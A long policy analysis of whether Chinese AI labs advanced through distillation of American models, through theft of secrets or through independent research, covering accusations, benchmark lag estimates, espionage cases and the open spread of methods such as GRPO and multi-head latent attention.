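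The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations that DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini, GPT and xAI's Grok, that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government directed them. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

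The agencies also pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it got through distillation. That is true, but the figure also leaves out all the experiments before DeepSeek-V3's final training run, and adding the price of the answers would hardly change it. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek produced 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $4,500. Even a hundred times as many would have cost less than half a million dollars. DeepSeek's main saving would have been some of the research that American companies had paid for to make their models give good answers.

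The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee reached a broader conclusion in a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, published on 20 November. They found that "much of the PRC’s apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The Select Committee's release announcing the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), lists "potential for unauthorized distillation" among the subjects of the inquiry.

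The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. All three use Chinese models, but that gives them no special knowledge of how Chinese companies trained those models. The committees' information about training came from classified briefings, conversations with leading AI developers, and public research that included the September advisory. The classified briefings may have contained new evidence. If they didn't, the finding probably rests largely on the same companies' logs as the earlier accusations, so it should not count as independent confirmation of them.

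### How much distillation explains

The agencies made the strongest claim, that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. Anthropic wrote that Chinese advances depend on distillation "in significant part".

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions against companies that commit fraud but thinks Washington exaggerates what they gain. He cites an essay by Nathan Lambert, one of the two researchers behind the ATOM download counts, for the view that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get reasoning behaviour started. The laboratories still do serious engineering research of their own. Fedasiuk attributes DeepSeek's breakthrough with R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its own method of running many AI agents together.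 He expects that ending the extraction would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

OpenAI's Dean Ball, who criticized Moonshot's decision to release K3's weights, also conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance, according to 李. His concession has some credibility because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has made distillation accusations itself.

The most detailed public attempt to quantify the practice is *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. It relies on Anthropic's own figures from February and June, which total at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude and about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It also compares the best American and Chinese models on an index from Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks.

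| | American lead on the index |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 points |
| January 2025 | About 3 points |
| November 2025 | About 9 points |
| July 2026 (Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 points |

If distillation had been the main reason the gap narrowed, the gap should have narrowed fastest during the biggest campaigns. Most of the narrowing happened before January 2025, whereas the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. The American lead then grew during 2025, when several of the alleged campaigns were under way. But it shrank again in 2026, when Anthropic reported its highest volumes, so the evidence is mixed. Chinese developers had also used the outputs of American models on a smaller scale from 2023, as Cui and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmarks cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those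 of distillation.

The number of exchanges gives another rough check. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples used to train its small R1 models. That is too few for imitation alone to explain much, although answers used for grading could have mattered more. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the size of the R1 set, and Alibaba's 151 million are almost 190 times its size. Those volumes could significantly improve a model's coding. But one programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and a developer may discard most of the answers it collects.

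Training the same model with and without the American answers would show clearly how much they help. Only the Chinese companies could run this experiment, and they have no reason to publish the results. DeepSeek's test on the Qwen model shows that worked solutions can greatly improve a small model when they come from a much stronger one. Large models close to the frontier probably gain less, and DeepSeek concluded that surpassing the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

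The public evidence therefore supports Fedasiuk's view better than the committees'. Distillation probably gave some Chinese models reasoning and coding abilities sooner, but nobody has shown that most of the progress depends on it.

### Whether distillation counts as theft

Distillation on its own is an ordinary technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate and notes that leading companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Cases differ in how the developer got the answers.

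| Source of the answers | What the teacher's owner agreed to | Likely legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model with a permissive licence, such as R1 | Training other models | None |
| Web pages where users have posted them | Usually nothing specific | Unclear, often none |
| A paid account in the developer's own name | Ordinary use, but usually not training a competitor | Breach of contract |
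| Accounts under false identities | Nothing | Fraud or unauthorised computer access |

A start-up in France could buy millions of answers from Claude under its own name. If it trained a competing model on them, Anthropic could close its account or sue for breach of contract, but few people would call it theft. A start-up in Beijing cannot become a customer, because Anthropic excludes China for national security reasons. If it trained the same model on the same answers, its conduct would be worse mainly because it had lied to get them.

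SCSP and Fedasiuk both judge distillation by whether it is authorised and whether it involves fraud. Fedasiuk adds that a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, since any customer can use the answers it buys as training data. His rule is hard to apply to an engineer in China who gets programming help through a reseller and saves the answers. SCSP accepts that traffic through a reseller does not prove that every customer is distilling.

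American law is also unclear. The experts Shen quotes pointed out that a model's outputs are not copyrighted. According to Just Security, it is unsettled whether outputs collected in bulk can be trade secrets, and the law against unauthorised computer access may apply better to the use of false accounts. The trade-secret argument looks weak for answers that a company sells to millions of people, but stronger for reasoning that it hides from them.

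Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on web text, often without permission. Elon Musk said that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that American courts can deal with copyright claims against American companies, and that the government's interest in keeping these capabilities from China's military does not depend on whether the companies behaved well. That is a good argument for government action, but it does little to show that taking a model's answers is theft while taking an author's books is not.

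People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether theft was redundant, depending on how they classify distillation. Those who count it as an open channel, because the answers were for sale, can say that Chinese companies got nearly everything they needed without stealing, while those who count all of it as theft have to conclude that theft contributed something to several leading Chinese models.

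Without the false accounts, Chinese companies would still have had answers posted on the web, open-weight teacher models such as R1, and their own reinforcement learning. They would have lost large-scale access to the newest American models, which matters most when those models can do something that no open model can. The false accounts gave them only answers, so a company that wanted Anthropic's weights or unpublished training methods would still have had to get them some other way.

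## What American labs do not publish

American laboratories used to publish much of what they now keep secret. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of layers, the main training settings and the share of each source in the training text. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these. OpenAI withheld the architecture, the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation and how it built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time.

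The GPT-4 report still contained something useful to competitors. OpenAI explained that it had forecast the model's final error from much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It fitted a curve to their results,

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*,

where *C* is the computation used in training, and the forecast for GPT-4 turned out to be accurate. Competitors learned that such forecasts were possible, but OpenAI did not publish the values of *a*, *b* and *c*.

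Google later became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper under the new rules. Google DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field.

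Companies now publish long documents with their models, but most of the pages describe tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has about 120 pages, mostly on dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour and safeguards. It describes the training text only by type, such as public web pages, material from other companies, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, from the same year, gives a little more engineering detail, including that the models were mixtures of experts and that Google trained them on several groups of 8,960 chips each. It does not give the number of weights or training tokens.

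In 2026 outsiders often could not even estimate how much computation went into a closed model. In a table of models published in May, Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, it gives 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It is also confident in its figure for OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Releasing a model's weights reveals its size and architecture, so outsiders then need only the number of training tokens to estimate the computation.

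The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, according to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index. Disclosure probably fell by less than the scores did, because the newer edition used some different questions and added several companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI.

### Where the secrets are

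Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort secret methods by when developers use them. Some, such as a new way of cleaning text, improve pretraining. Others improve a model after pretraining, usually at low cost. A third kind makes a finished model cheaper to run or improves how its running time is used. The scheme excludes raw data, weights, and anything already public.

Unpublished methods are found in code, internal documents and people's memories, as well as in slides for executives and chats between engineers. How easily a method leaks depends partly on its size. Stealing a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code requires copying files, but an employee can explain a new setting in conversation. Valuable ideas are often short enough to leak this way. The people RAND consulted thought that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard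 phone call.

Outsiders can also infer some methods from the product. Anyone who uses a reasoning model can see that it works through problems before answering, but a technique that makes training more stable may leave no visible trace. Such a technique stays secret longer than a visible one if employees don't disclose it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, most of them carried over from RAND's earlier work on protecting weights. The six they added include coaxing information out of employees in conversation, exploiting former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Internal AI tools are a newer weakness, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show engineers material from projects they aren't supposed to know about.

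The study drew on 20 specialists, who worried most about people, including employees who say too much at conferences or parties. They thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems. The researchers collected these opinions about what is feasible at and around a workshop in May 2025. The opinions don't show how often such thefts happen or how much any thief has gained.

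RAND's main remedy is to divide information so that few people know a whole method. Defending against the most capable intelligence services could mean shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Such measures would slow a laboratory's research, since engineers would find it harder to learn from one another.

### What better methods are worth

RAND reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, which RAND rounds to three. Training computation also grew about fivefold a year, so the combined effect was equivalent to increasing computation roughly 15-fold each year.

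The halving time comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 published test results. The tests measured how well language models predicted two standard collections of English text. The researchers then added the year to a scaling law like the one behind Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N*e<sup>*gt*</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + *B*/(*D*e<sup>*ht*</sup>)<sup>β</sup>,

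where *t* is the model's date and *g* and *h* are rates of improvement. A model from a later year behaves as if it had more weights and more text than it really has, and the fitted rates show how much more. The uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly gain of anywhere between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

RAND also cites *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, for the threefold figure. The study estimated how quickly the cost of running a model of a given quality fell, after allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A method can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so this second estimate gives only limited support to the first.

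Neither number measures the value of secrets. Ho and colleagues' data came from models whose developers had published results, and many of the improvements were public too. Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed most of the gain over that period to the transformer replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM. It also found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, while many smaller improvements helped little. A laboratory that stole everything a competitor had kept back for a year might therefore gain much less than a factor of three. It might also gain more, if the best recent ideas are unpublished. The published data end too early to settle this.

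### Loss spikes and tacit knowledge

During a long training run, a model's error should fall slowly and fairly smoothly. Sometimes it jumps, which engineers call a loss spike, and the model may recover in a few minutes or never. Google had about 20 spikes while training PaLM, its 2022 model with 540 billion weights. Each time, the engineers restarted from a copy saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text.

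Google found that the spikes in PaLM's training loss came from specific batches of text combined with a particular state of the model's weights, because training on the same batches from a different saved copy of the model produced no spike. The smaller versions of PaLM had no spikes, so a team that had trained only small models would first meet the problem during its most expensive run.

Tsinghua University's team had similar trouble training GLM-130B that year. The team noticed that training usually collapsed a few steps after unusually large corrections to the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, so it shrank those corrections to a tenth of their size. Training then became stable enough to finish.

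Both teams published their fixes, so a newcomer can copy them. Papers are less helpful for deciding what to do in the first minutes of a new spike. The cause may be a faulty chip, a learning rate that is too high, or something that will pass within an hour. Going back to the previous day's copy of the model discards a day of training, which costs about $98,000 on 2,048 chips at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for Yi. An engineer who has watched many runs is more likely to make the right decision, but may not be able to explain how. In 2022, Meta published the log its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, which records such decisions as they were made, but few laboratories have released anything similar.

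A stolen list of settings would leave out the same practical experience that a paper does, so hiring the engineer works better. This gap may be closing, as Andrew Lohn (2026) argued in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. They are hard to build from stolen designs and harder to keep running, because the necessary experience is in the minds of teams of engineers. But companies are now recording such experience in files for AI agents to use, and hackers can copy those files.

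This also seems to apply to model training, though Lohn did not make that connection. If AI agents watch a laboratory's training runs and help repair them, their logs will record what each failure looked like and what fixed it. A thief with those logs would have some of the knowledge that previously only an experienced employee could supply.

### From o1 to R1

Competitors can also rediscover a method that a lab keeps secret. When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it did not publish the training method, but it did disclose that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning. Two charts showed that scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose as OpenAI used more computation for this training and as the model used more on each answer. GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems, while o1 solved 74%.

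OpenAI also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, in which the model tried an approach, found a mistake and started again. OpenAI did not describe the practice problems, the rewards or the learning algorithm.

A competitor could conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning was worth a serious investment but still had to find a version that worked. Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI had searched through partial solutions or used a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well at large scale.

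DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained it. DeepSeek trained the simplest version, R1-Zero, from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 without worked examples. It gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, such as a number or a piece of code. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program gave one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning in the required place.

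The training then compared each answer with the rest of its group. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for answer *i*, its score is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, 4 of which are correct and earn 1 point while the others earn 0. Each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the high-scoring answers more likely and those in the others less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the differences from the mean are zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

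R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its own work without having seen examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce most of the 800,000 examples that it later trained its small models on. It then fine-tuned V3 again on the same examples and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as the full version of o1.

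DeepSeek had published an important part of R1's training method before o1 appeared. This was the group-scoring method, GRPO, described in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. On the day R1 was released, Moonshot published a report on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, which was also trained without a search or a step-by-step grader. Within days, a small group at Berkeley used the published idea to teach a model with 3 billion weights an arithmetic game for about $30.

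The Berkeley result is good evidence that DeepSeek's method works as described and can be used without OpenAI's files. It cannot show how DeepSeek arrived at the method. DeepSeek's paper would look the same if a former OpenAI employee had told the company which ideas to drop. DeepSeek also did not release the data for V3 or the first readable examples for R1, so outsiders could not check whether some of the model's ability came from distillation. The timing, the earlier paper and Moonshot's similar result make independent work the most likely explanation for the method.

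### How far behind the best models are

Recent estimates put competitors about four to eight months behind American laboratories, depending on the models and tests used. If secrets gave those laboratories a lasting advantage, their competitors should stay further behind than that.

Epoch AI used its combined index of benchmarks to compare open-weight and closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This definition of catching up is generous, because the open model only has to score higher in 5% of simulated reruns. If its estimated score must be higher, the average lag is six months. In a separate comparison by country, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since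 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students taking an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance of success is

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by fitting them to the test results. On its ability scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro would solve half the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that open-weight model with GPT-5.2, which was about six months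 older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. The institute gave models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and also told them to attack simulated company networks. On the tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older, and on the networks it matched one almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for the later GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened again.

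| | Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | Many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter definition) |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | Many benchmarks | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Four subjects | About 6 months |
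| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

How far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro appears depends on the test. It is about two months behind on DeepSeek's own results, five on AISI's separate hacking tasks and eight on CAISI's wider set. On a public science exam, V4 Pro scored 90% and the American Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to, so private tests are a better guide.

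The true gap may be larger than any of these figures, because labs do not always release their best models. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) compared Moonshot's new model with the strongest American ones in a simulated 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, something only four publicly released closed models had done before.

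A six-month lag is weak evidence of how the follower caught up. It could have read papers, rediscovered a method, bought answers through false accounts or stolen a recipe, and its test scores would not show which. Computing power also affects the lag, so a company short of chips could be six months behind despite knowing every American secret, and one with plenty of chips could catch up without knowing any. Changes in the lag are also hard to interpret, because it shrinks when the leaders slow down or delay a release.

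### What thieves are known to have taken

Criminal cases give more direct evidence about theft, but only about discovered thefts. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. He pasted text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which kept Google from noticing at first.

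While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The material concerned Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, the network cards that connect the machines, and the software that runs one job across thousands of chips. Papers describe such systems only in outline, and a model's weights reveal almost nothing about them.

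Ding's files would have been most useful to a company building its own data centres and chips. They were not instructions for building a language model, and the public case does not connect them to any Chinese model. Google had designed much of this technology around its own hardware, so a company with Huawei's or Nvidia's chips would have had to adapt it. But a company that could not get Nvidia's best chips might have learned a great deal from a competitor that had designed its own.

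Lohn told the commission that American AI companies were easy targets in some ways. Many are young, with little experience of serious espionage, and their business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. He also said that code leaked by accident from Anthropic around the end of March 2026 included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. He assumed that Chinese developers had read the code, which would have let them learn one of the company's defences without breaking in.

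In Lohn's view, China had limited reason to steal American models until recently. Its companies were competing to spread cheap models that were good enough, and the government feared dependence on foreign technology. That changed when the leading models became good at hacking. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available when Lohn testified, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Anthropic also held a list of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable even to a spy with no interest in training models. Lohn said China had already recruited researchers, smuggled chips and trained on American models' outputs to get AI technology, but he gave no example of it stealing a leading model's weights or an unpublished training method.

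## Chinese labs as publishers of models and methods

Chinese companies began to publish more while the leading American laboratories were publishing less. Developers in other countries now adapt Chinese models and copy the methods behind them, and Chinese companies learn from one another's releases in the same way.

### Counting the use of Chinese models

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models released since ChatGPT. They counted total downloads, new derivative models on Hugging Face, and the tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account.

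| | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of Chinese models | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| New derivatives of European models | 58% (January 2024) | 4% (February 2026) |
| New derivatives of Meta's models | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| OpenRouter tokens, Chinese open models | 2.8% (14 months before) | 72.7% (January 2026) |
| OpenRouter tokens, Meta's models | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (August 2025) |

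People who upload a fine-tuned model usually tag it with the name of the model they started from. Lambert and Brand counted these tags, leaving out models with five downloads or fewer and copies that only repackage a model for home computers. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69%, almost all of China's 70%.

The tags show which model developers chose but not where they live. An engineer in Hangzhou who fine-tunes Qwen adds as much to the Chinese share as one in Texas, so part of the rise may come from Chinese developers switching from Llama to a domestic model. The count also misses models that companies fine-tune but never upload.

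Downloads are a cruder measure. Every request for a model's files counts, so a company whose automated tests fetch the same small model each night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while one that serves a million customers from a single saved copy adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of all downloads, and small Qwen models are especially popular. The total also depends on what people count. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, put worldwide downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion in April, almost nine times Lambert and Brand's figure for March.

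The OpenRouter figures come closer to actual use, because they measure the text that models read and write. But they cover only the ten busiest open models each month, so China's 72.7% is not its share of all AI use, and Meta's zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten. Shares can also change quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% by January.

Scientific papers give more information about who the users are, because they list their authors' institutions. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a language model from papers that only mentioned one. Among the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 22.0% used Qwen and 8.6% used Llama, whose share had peaked at 12.0% a year earlier. After adjustment for field and date, Chinese open-weight models were about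 four times as common in papers from Chinese institutions (37.1%) as in papers with no visible link to China (9.2%).

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found instead that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese models at broadly similar rates. But they searched only titles and abstracts, where a model's name tends to appear if the paper is about that model, so Dunivin's figures are better evidence of which models researchers use in their work.

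Jin and colleagues also found that American patents often mention Llama or ChatGPT but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that a good deal of commercial use of the Chinese models goes unmentioned because lawyers are cautious. Delay may also explain part of the gap. The US patent office normally keeps applications secret for 18 months, so few of those filed after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 would have been public by mid-2026.

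### Multi-head latent attention

Foreign developers also adopted methods published in papers by Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024. Like grouped-query attention, MLA reduces the memory a model needs to store keys and values.

Sharing keys and values between heads can cost some quality. MLA lets every head have its own but stores only a short summary from which the model can compute them. If *h* is the list of numbers for a token, the model stores

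*c* = *Dh*,

where the matrix *D* makes the list much shorter. The key and value for head *i* are then

*k*<sub>i</sub> = *U*<sub>i</sub>*c* and *v*<sub>i</sub> = *V*<sub>i</sub>*c*,

and the model learns all these matrices in training.

Rebuilding every key for each new token would be slow, but the model can avoid it. The score between a query *q*<sub>i</sub> and a key is

*q*<sub>i</sub> · (*U*<sub>i</sub>*c*) = (*U*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>*q*<sub>i</sub>) · *c*,

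so the model transforms the query once and compares it directly with the stored summaries. RoPE would spoil this shortcut, because it puts a different rotation between the query and the summary for every position. DeepSeek therefore gives each token a small extra key that carries the position and serves all the heads.

In DeepSeek-V3, the summary has 512 numbers and the extra key has 64. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes up

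(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 ≈ 70,000 bytes.

With ordinary attention, DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads would need about 4 million bytes of cache per token, 57 times as much as with the method V3 uses. Yi-34B, which has a twentieth of V3's weights and uses grouped-query attention, needs about 246,000 bytes per token.

American software widely supports MLA. Nvidia's Megatron can train models with it, and vLLM, which grew out of Berkeley's work on PagedAttention, can run them. American models use it less often. The search company Perplexity's R1 1776 has it because it is a further-trained version of R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and the larger Olmo 3 all use grouped-query attention. Closed American models may use MLA or something better, but their developers don't disclose this.

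### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's method for training reasoning models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), spread further. The earlier standard was PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO typically trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn, then scores the answer by how far its reward exceeds the prediction. The critic is often as big as the model itself. At 16 bytes per weight, training a critic with 32 billion weights takes another 512 gigabytes of memory.

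GRPO needs no critic because it compares each answer's score with the average score for a group of answers to the same problem. One drawback is that the model has to write many answers to every problem. The method is also imprecise, since every token in an answer gets the same score, including the tokens of a mistaken step that the model later corrected.

Like PPO, GRPO limits how far one round of training can push the model. If ρ is the new probability of a token divided by the old one and *A* is the answer's score, training tries to increase

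min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token in a good answer gains nothing by going above 1.2 times its old probability. A token at 50% can therefore rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so unusual ideas catch on slowly.

Other Asian researchers soon improved the method. In March 2025, a group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, which raises the upper limit to 1.28. DAPO also replaces any problem in the batch that the model gets right every time or wrong every time. Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore proposed removing the division by the standard deviation. When almost all the answers to a problem earn the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard problems too much influence.

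The Allen Institute for AI used GRPO with all of these changes to train Olmo 3. Nvidia used GRPO for Nemotron 3 Nano, and Hugging Face's training library includes a ready-made version. The Berkeley group behind the $30 arithmetic experiment built its program on verl, ByteDance's open library for reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3 also learned from the outputs of Chinese models. For one stage of training, the Allen Institute collected pairs of answers to the same question, one from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, and trained Olmo to prefer the larger model's answer. This is distillation too, but Alibaba's licence allows it, so the Allen Institute could describe it openly in its report.

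### Balancing the experts

DeepSeek also found a simple way to spread tokens evenly across the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. In these models, a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If some experts do slightly better at first, the router sends them more tokens, they learn more, and the others hardly improve. Developers used to counter this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the error that training minimizes. But training then has to balance predicting the text against using the experts equally.

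DeepSeek gave each expert *i* an adjustment *b*<sub>i</sub>. The router picks the experts with the highest *s*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>i</sub>, where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the router's score for that expert, but uses only *s*<sub>i</sub> to decide how much each chosen expert contributes. After every training step, the program lowers *b*<sub>i</sub> slightly for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. This evens out the load and interferes little with what the model learns.

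Nvidia used this method, together with a weak version of the old penalty, when it trained Nemotron 3 Nano from scratch. This is better evidence of influence than R1 1776, which has DeepSeek's architecture only because it started from DeepSeek's weights.

### Meta and the American retreat

Meta was the main American publisher of weights until 2025. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in an essay that open-source AI was "the path forward". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Llama 4 had meanwhile disappointed many developers, and Meta's share on OpenRouter collapsed. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, but not its weights. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* reported in July that Zuckerberg had promised "aggressive" prices for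 Meta's first premium AI.

Meta still published some models. In September 2025 it released the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter research model for programming, and in November it released the weights of SAM 3, which finds objects in images and video. Both are useful to researchers, but neither replaces Llama as a general model that other companies can build on.

Other American companies partly filled the gap. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Lambert and Brand found that 180 days after release, the larger gpt-oss had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. Between July 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI's open models had 79 million downloads, DeepSeek's had 118 million, and Nvidia's had 31 million.

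OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but not those of the stronger GPT-5, which it released two days later. Chinese companies more often publish their flagship models. Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that on 13 August 2026 DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro and Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. According to Stanford HAI, Baidu also published the weights of some flagships after previously keeping its models closed. A Chinese developer that wants to build on the best available weights will therefore often find them at a domestic competitor.

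### Learning from one another inside China

Technical reports show Chinese laboratories adopting one another's methods within months. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, uses MLA and another DeepSeek method called sparse attention, in which a lightweight scorer picks out about 2,000 earlier tokens and the model ignores the rest. DeepSeek had published sparse attention five months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 models pass information between layers using a method that DeepSeek developed from a ByteDance design.

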